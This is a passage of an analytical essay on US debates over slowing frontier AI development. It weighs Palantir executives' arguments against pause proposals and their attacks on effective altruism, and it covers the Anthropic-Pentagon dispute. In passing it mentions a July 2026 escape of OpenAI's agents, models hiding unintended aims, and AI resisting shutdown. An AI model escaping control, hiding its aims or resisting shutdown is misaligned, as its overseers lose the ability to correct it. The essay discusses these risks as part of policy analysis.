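| Six-month unilateral pause | 6 | 0 | 2 months |
| Slowdown to half speed for a year, America alone | 6 | 0 | 2 months |
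| Twelve-month unilateral pause | 12 | 0 | China leads by 4 months |
| Twelve-month pause that both keep | 12 | 12 | 8 months |

Karp's argument is strong against the twelve-month unilateral pause but much weaker against the other proposals. Rules that slow America by 5% would take more than 13 years to use up its lead, which supports Alexander. The AI Futures Project also has a point, because working at half speed would use up America's lead in 16 months, and researchers may well need longer than that to learn how to control much more capable systems. A conditional pause limits the loss in advance to however long America is prepared to wait.

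The result depends heavily on the assumed starting lead. If the lead were four months, a six-month pause would put China two months ahead. The other assumptions probably make delay look more harmful than it is. Chinese labs have advanced partly by copying American ones, so they would have less to copy during a pause. American companies could also keep building data centers while training was paused, then catch up faster. A safety rule that made models harder to steal might even lengthen the lead. But if AI is about to automate AI research, the next few months could matter far more than earlier ones, and even a short delay might be harmful.

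### Cheating and loss of control

Verification is the hardest problem for supporters of an agreed pause. Satellites can spot a large data center, and its electricity use indicates its rough size. But an outsider can't easily tell whether its chips are training a new model or running an existing one for customers. Inspectors would have to enter sites that the American and Chinese governments regard as military and commercial secrets, or install monitoring equipment there. Better methods also keep reducing the hardware that a given model needs, so a site that is too small to matter now might matter a year later.

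In the example, if China secretly continued at full speed through a twelve-month pause, America's eight-month lead would become a four-month deficit. If inspectors caught the cheating after three months and America resumed at once, it would still be five months ahead. The pause is therefore a reasonable bet only if inspectors can detect cheating well before the lead runs out. America would also have to persuade China to sign an agreement that would freeze it in second place. China would probably want something in return, such as advanced chips, which would shorten the American lead once the pause ended.

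Karp's case for deterrence assumes that the country leading the AI race can direct its own weapons. His side therefore has to explain what happens if America wins and can't control what it has built. Karp wrote in 2023 that the machine must remain subordinate to its creator, and also that its creators don't understand how it works. He doesn't say in the op-ed or the Senate statement how America would know that the machine was subordinate, or what it should do if it wasn't. If the most advanced American system failed its safety tests while China was two months behind, Karp's argument about adversaries would favor deploying it anyway, and America would have a lead over China but a system that neither country could control.

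## What Karp and Sankar say of "doomers" and of the frontier labs

Karp and Sankar also respond to the warnings by attacking the people who make them. The common label for such people is "doomers", a dismissive word for anyone who thinks advanced AI may well cause catastrophe. The attacks tend to conflate three claims, each of which could be true without the others: that the predictions are false, that the people making them are driven by a belief system, and that these people benefit from making them.

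The claims also need different evidence. Calling the predictions false requires evidence about machines, for example that developers can reliably catch unintended aims before a model is able to hide them. Calling them a belief system requires evidence about how people came to their views and whether test results ever change them. Claiming that people make them for gain requires signs that the warnings increase when they are profitable and stop when they cost money. Showing that somebody profits isn't enough, because people can also profit from fear of a real danger, as insurers do with fire.

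A person's beliefs and motives matter when the public has to take their word. Nobody can check Evan Hubinger's estimate of the odds of extinction by redoing a calculation, so it's fair to ask what shaped his judgment. The July 2026 escape of OpenAI's agents is different because it is a fact about what software did.

The psychologist Steven Pinker disputes the predictions themselves. He has argued for years that intelligence doesn't by itself bring a wish to dominate. The usual reply is that a machine could resist being switched off without such a wish. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) distinguishes AI safety from AI doom. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, called Pinker's public writing on the subject "dishonorable" and accused him of personal attacks, which Pinker denies.

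### Sankar's essay on effective altruism

Sankar makes all three claims. His essay was out by September 14, 2026, the day of Trump's "hoax" posts. Sankar (2026), in *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings*, calls effective altruism "the unseen force driving AI safety discourse" and says its supporters want to restrict Americans' access to the century's most important technology. He gives several reasons:

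- Overlapping institutions and fortunes pay both for building AI and for efforts to govern it.
- Effective altruists rank all needs by one calculation, so they give no special place to the United States, to humanity or to people now alive. He mentions their concern for the welfare of shrimp.
- They resemble Lenin's "vanguard", a small group that claims special insight into the future and a right to make others comply.

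The essay opens with Coxon's resignation. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'Attempted Coup': Palantir CTO Shyam Sankar Slams Dangerous Ideology* that the essay also uses Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency founder who promised his fortune to protecting humanity and went to prison for fraud, as an example of how the movement's language can hide self-interest.

Sankar is largely right about the money, and Americans should know about it when they hear the warnings. Bankman-Fried was an early investor in Anthropic, as was Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder and effective altruism's largest donor. *Palantir's CTO claims AI researchers are smoking* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) adds that many effective altruists work on safety at Anthropic and OpenAI, and that the movement-aligned Open Philanthropy Action Fund lobbies for AI regulation. From the left, Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly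 Just Funding Itself* (2026) also criticizes the movement, arguing that its money increasingly goes to its own members.

But some of the sharpest complaints about these ties come from people who want AI companies to slow down more. Holly Elmore, who came out of effective altruism and founded the protest group PauseAI US, has criticized the movement for being too close to Anthropic. Coxon attacked Anthropic itself. Such critics would be hard to explain if the warnings were a cover for the movement's investments.

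Sankar's point about morality is weaker than it looks. A 10% chance that everyone dies within a decade is an expected loss of about 34 million Americans, so someone who cares only about Americans alive today has plenty of reason to worry. The movement's unusual ethics matter more when the odds are tiny. At one in a million, a person would probably have to count the vast number of people who might live in the future before accepting the sacrifices a slowdown would require. Sankar would therefore have to show that the odds are very low, which his moral criticism can't do.

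The word "coup" fits badly because people who seize power bypass the elected government, whereas Coxon's supporters and the employees who signed the July statement are asking it to act. Sankar has also complained on X of a "tiny group of technocrats". That complaint has some merit, because a few hundred specialists do have an outsized influence on proposals that would affect everyone. But it applies at least as well to the companies trying to build superintelligence, because voters haven't approved that either.

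Alex Bores doesn't fit the theory well. He worked at Palantir before entering politics, yet came to favor the kind of rules that Sankar distrusts. As a member of the New York State Assembly, he sponsored the RAISE Act, which requires the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and he got it passed by persuading other elected legislators. Sankar could reply that the movement's donors help to set such agendas. That may be true, but it is an objection to donors' influence in politics, and Silicon Valley's opponents of regulation also have plenty of money.

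### The "machine God"

On October 11, 2026, Sankar appeared on *Face the Nation*, a CBS political interview program. He described effective altruism as a "millenarian doomsday cult meets messianic complex" (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*) and said most of America's roughly 2,000 AI researchers share its worldview. He called Coxon's criticism theological rather than scientific.

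Sankar explained this with a saying often attributed to the philosopher Blaise Pascal, that every human heart has a god-shaped hole. People in Silicon Valley, he said, have filled theirs with "the machine God of AGI". He had told Ross Douthat of *The New York Times* much the same in an interview, *What Palantir Sees* (2025), almost a year before Coxon resigned, so the theory wasn't a response to anything Coxon said.

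Sankar told CBS, as proof of a "mass psychosis", that many AI researchers have taken up smoking to show their faith that AI will cure cancer. Gruber (2026), in *Shyam Sankar, CTO of Palantir, Says AI Researchers Have Started Smoking*, regrets that Sankar named nobody, though Gruber calls Anthropic's researchers "religious kooks". Quiroz-Gutierrez found only a *Business Insider* report about startup founders, some of whom smoke partly to network. Even if the story is true, it isn't an example of doomerism, because people who smoke in the belief that AI will cure cancer expect AI to go well.

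In the interview, Sankar therefore groups the industry's optimists with its pessimists. Maréchal (2026) does the same in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, which calls the belief in coming superintelligence cult-like and notes that SpaceX relied on it in its pitch to investors. If she is right, this belief drives the race as well as the fear of it, and people who want to go faster should examine their own assumptions.

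Sankar gave no evidence that most researchers share the movement's worldview, and Quiroz-Gutierrez points out that not every AI safety researcher belongs to the movement. If most researchers were worried, it could be because effective altruists who were already afraid sought jobs in AI, or because researchers became afraid after seeing what the systems do. A survey could separate these explanations by asking what researchers believed before they were hired and whether colleagues with no link to the movement had reached the same view. Geoffrey Hinton, for example, spent decades building neural networks before he became a prominent critic.

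The idea of an AI doomsday is also older than effective altruism. Sankar said the movement's followers had been thinking about such scenarios since the early 2000s, but the movement is only about 15 years old. The mathematician Alan Turing said in a 1951 lecture that people should at some stage expect machines to take control. Duncan (2026), in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, tells a long and unflattering history of the rationalist community, which is closely tied to effective altruism, including its abusive experiments and race science. He thinks this history matters because the community's alumni are now asking for public trust. It does bear on trust, but their technical arguments could still be sound, and somebody would have to examine them.

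Sankar gave Douthat a more technical argument. Briefly's *Palantir CTO says AI doomerism is driven by a lack of religion* quotes him granting that models get better and asking why anyone expects a cliff "where they somehow turn us into house cats". It is a good question, because progress in AI has mostly been incremental. But there could be danger without a cliff. If models improve steadily and people's ability to check them improves more slowly, the models will eventually become too capable for people to check, possibly without anyone noticing.

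Sankar made a better point in an interview with Ben Thompson of the technology newsletter Stratechery, published on October 29. Constantin (2026), in *Palantir CTO says he doesn’t regret working with Anthropic*, reports his view that talk of either utopia or extinction denies human agency, and with it the duty to engineer AI carefully. Amodei also rejects the idea that the odds of disaster are fixed. He and Sankar disagree about whether careful engineering needs more time than the present pace allows, and religion has no bearing on that question.

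### Karp on liability and nationalization

Karp's attack is narrower. According to *Our Straussian Techocracy* in Liberties, his book with Zamiska criticizes effective altruists for flattening complex moral problems into equations because they fear big ideas. But in 2026 he mostly criticized the companies, attacking their motives without denying the danger.

On September 17, five days after the lab leaders called for a slowdown, Karp told CNBC that he saw the labs' warnings as a bid for protection from liability. He predicted that this would end in the government nationalizing the companies. The reasoning is presumably that a lab operating under federal rules could say after a disaster that it had followed them. The government would then bear the risk, and it would want control over what it was responsible for.

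The first step is doubtful. In American courts, evidence that a company knew of a danger generally helps the people suing it, and a lab's warning that its product might kill everyone is evidence of that kind. Warnings would protect the labs only if Congress also granted immunity to companies that met its standards. The test of Karp's theory is therefore whether the bills the labs support include such immunity. Amodei's five principles for legislation don't include it.

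The prediction of nationalization is more plausible. Fortune (2026) reported in March that Karp thought the government would not let AI companies regulate themselves while holding so much power, let alone dictate terms to it. The US government took control of nuclear technology after the Second World War for similar reasons. Karp's own model for AI, the Manhattan Project, was a government program from the start, so it's odd that he presents government control mainly as a threat.

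He also told CNBC that a lab which discloses a danger must act on it. This is hard to dispute, but it is also hard to reconcile with his opposition to slowing down. If a company finds that it can't control its next model, it would have to hold the model back. If every leading American lab found the same problem and followed Karp's advice, AI development would slow down. He could answer that a lab should act on specific, demonstrated faults and not on general fears. That would be sensible, but the lab would have to look thoroughly enough to find those faults.

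### The dispute over client data

In July and August 2026, Karp complained about the labs' use of their clients' data and, separately, about their politics, saying they had "Marxist" overtones. Farrell (2026), in *Palantir CEO Alex Karp doesn't hold back in interview*, described him as railing against the AI industry in the July interview.

The complaint about data deserves more attention, because a business that connects a model to its records may show the model's maker how the business works, and the maker might later sell a competing service. Anthropic and OpenAI say that by default they don't train models on business customers' data. That answers part of the worry, but a customer would still depend on a supplier that can change its prices, its terms or the model itself.

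Palantir's answer, "sovereign AI", reduces dependence on the labs, but the customer may come to depend on Palantir instead, because its software handles the customer's most sensitive records and is difficult to replace. Karp's warning about handing the labs the keys to an institution applies to any other company given the same control.

### Who gains from the warnings

Sankar told Douthat that doomerism was a "fundraising shtick" for the companies developing AI. A lab that says its product could end the world is also calling it extraordinarily powerful, which may attract investors. But a fundraising motive doesn't explain why people leave the labs. Coxon resigned before his Anthropic shares vested, according to a headline that Kanchwala's article links to, and he wrote that the fear inside the labs "is not a marketing stunt". Bilal Chughtai left a research job at Google DeepMind with a similar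 warning. Josh Engels moved from DeepMind to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. They gave up pay, influence over the models, or both. They gained attention, and a safety nonprofit does have more to do when people are worried, but these rewards are small compared with a career at a leading lab.

Public worry about AI is also too widespread to come from one movement. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, half of American adults said the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, and only 10% said they were more excited than concerned. Most of the concerned were probably not thinking of extinction. Still, Ted Cruz is not generally considered an effective altruist, and the historian Niall Ferguson warned of AI catastrophe in The Free Press days before it ran Sankar's essay.

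The same test applies to Palantir.

| Who | How alarm about AI could help | How it could hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier labs | Makes their models look powerful; may bring rules that smaller rivals can't afford | Delays, lawsuits, lost contracts |
| Researchers who resign | Attention, perhaps work in AI safety | Lost pay, shares and influence |
| Safety groups | More donations and political influence | Attacks on their funders |
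| Palantir | Customers who distrust the labs may buy "sovereign AI" | Slower adoption; fewer improvements in the models it relies on |

Palantir profits from military spending, which Karp wants Congress to increase, and it competes with the labs to sell AI to businesses. Sankar is also an officer in the Army Reserve. These interests give both men reasons to stress foreign enemies and to question the labs' honesty. Palantir's business interests fit less well with the two men's rhetoric about China. Constantin reports that Palantir doesn't itself use models from the Chinese company DeepSeek but lets its commercial customers choose their own models.

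Yet a slowdown in frontier training might not hurt Palantir much. Sankar thinks businesses have barely begun to use existing models, and if those models stopped improving for a while, customers could spend more on applying them. His hostility to the safety movement therefore can't be attributed simply to money, and his arguments deserve to be judged on their merits, as do those of the people he criticizes.

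### Palantir, Anthropic and the Pentagon

Palantir has meanwhile worked closely with Anthropic, the lab most associated with the safety movement. In November 2024 the two companies and Amazon's cloud business announced that they would offer the Claude models to American defense and intelligence agencies. Claude became part of Maven.

By early 2026, when American forces were using Claude in the war with Iran, Anthropic and the Pentagon had fallen out. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on the military's use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon stopped buying its products and labeled it a supply chain risk, a designation that can keep contractors from using a company's technology in military work. Anthropic sued, and on March 26 a federal judge issued a preliminary injunction in its favor, but the relationship did not recover. Fox News'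 *Ruthless exclusive* (2026) covers an August interview in which Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, was still explaining Anthropic's removal.

Karp sided with the government on the principle that suppliers shouldn't dictate terms to it. Elected leaders have a better claim than a software company to decide how a country fights, but a company may decline to sell for certain purposes, and the government can then buy elsewhere, as it did here. Karp had himself said in 2025 that nobody wants ordinary citizens to be surveilled, which was close to one of the uses Anthropic ruled out. Fortune noted that Palantir needs both its government contracts and access to frontier models, so a fight between the government and a frontier lab threatened its business.

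The dispute is also evidence about Anthropic's motives. Anthropic kept its limits even though it lost a major customer over them, and a company that used safety only as marketing would have been less likely to do that. The evidence isn't conclusive, because Anthropic's stand may have won it other customers.

Sankar told CBS in October that Claude had "already been replaced" at the Pentagon, with no effect on operations. He said the department now uses models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, along with open ones such as Nvidia's Nemotron. He also said that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it in four hours. He insisted that AI doesn't pick the targets. By his figures, assuming 40-hour weeks, human work per strike has fallen from about four hours to about 14 seconds. A person may still approve each target, but has very little time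 to find a mistake.

In the Stratechery interview, Sankar said that Palantir had been "stuck in the middle" of the dispute, and that he thought many of the parties had probably handled it badly. He said of the partnership, "I don't regret it," and that Palantir still works with Anthropic. This is consistent with what he told CBS, since Anthropic can lose the Pentagon as a customer and still serve Palantir's other customers. Palantir has since worked hard to let customers switch models safely. That protects customers if a lab withdraws or the government bans it, and it also makes each lab easier to replace without replacing Palantir.
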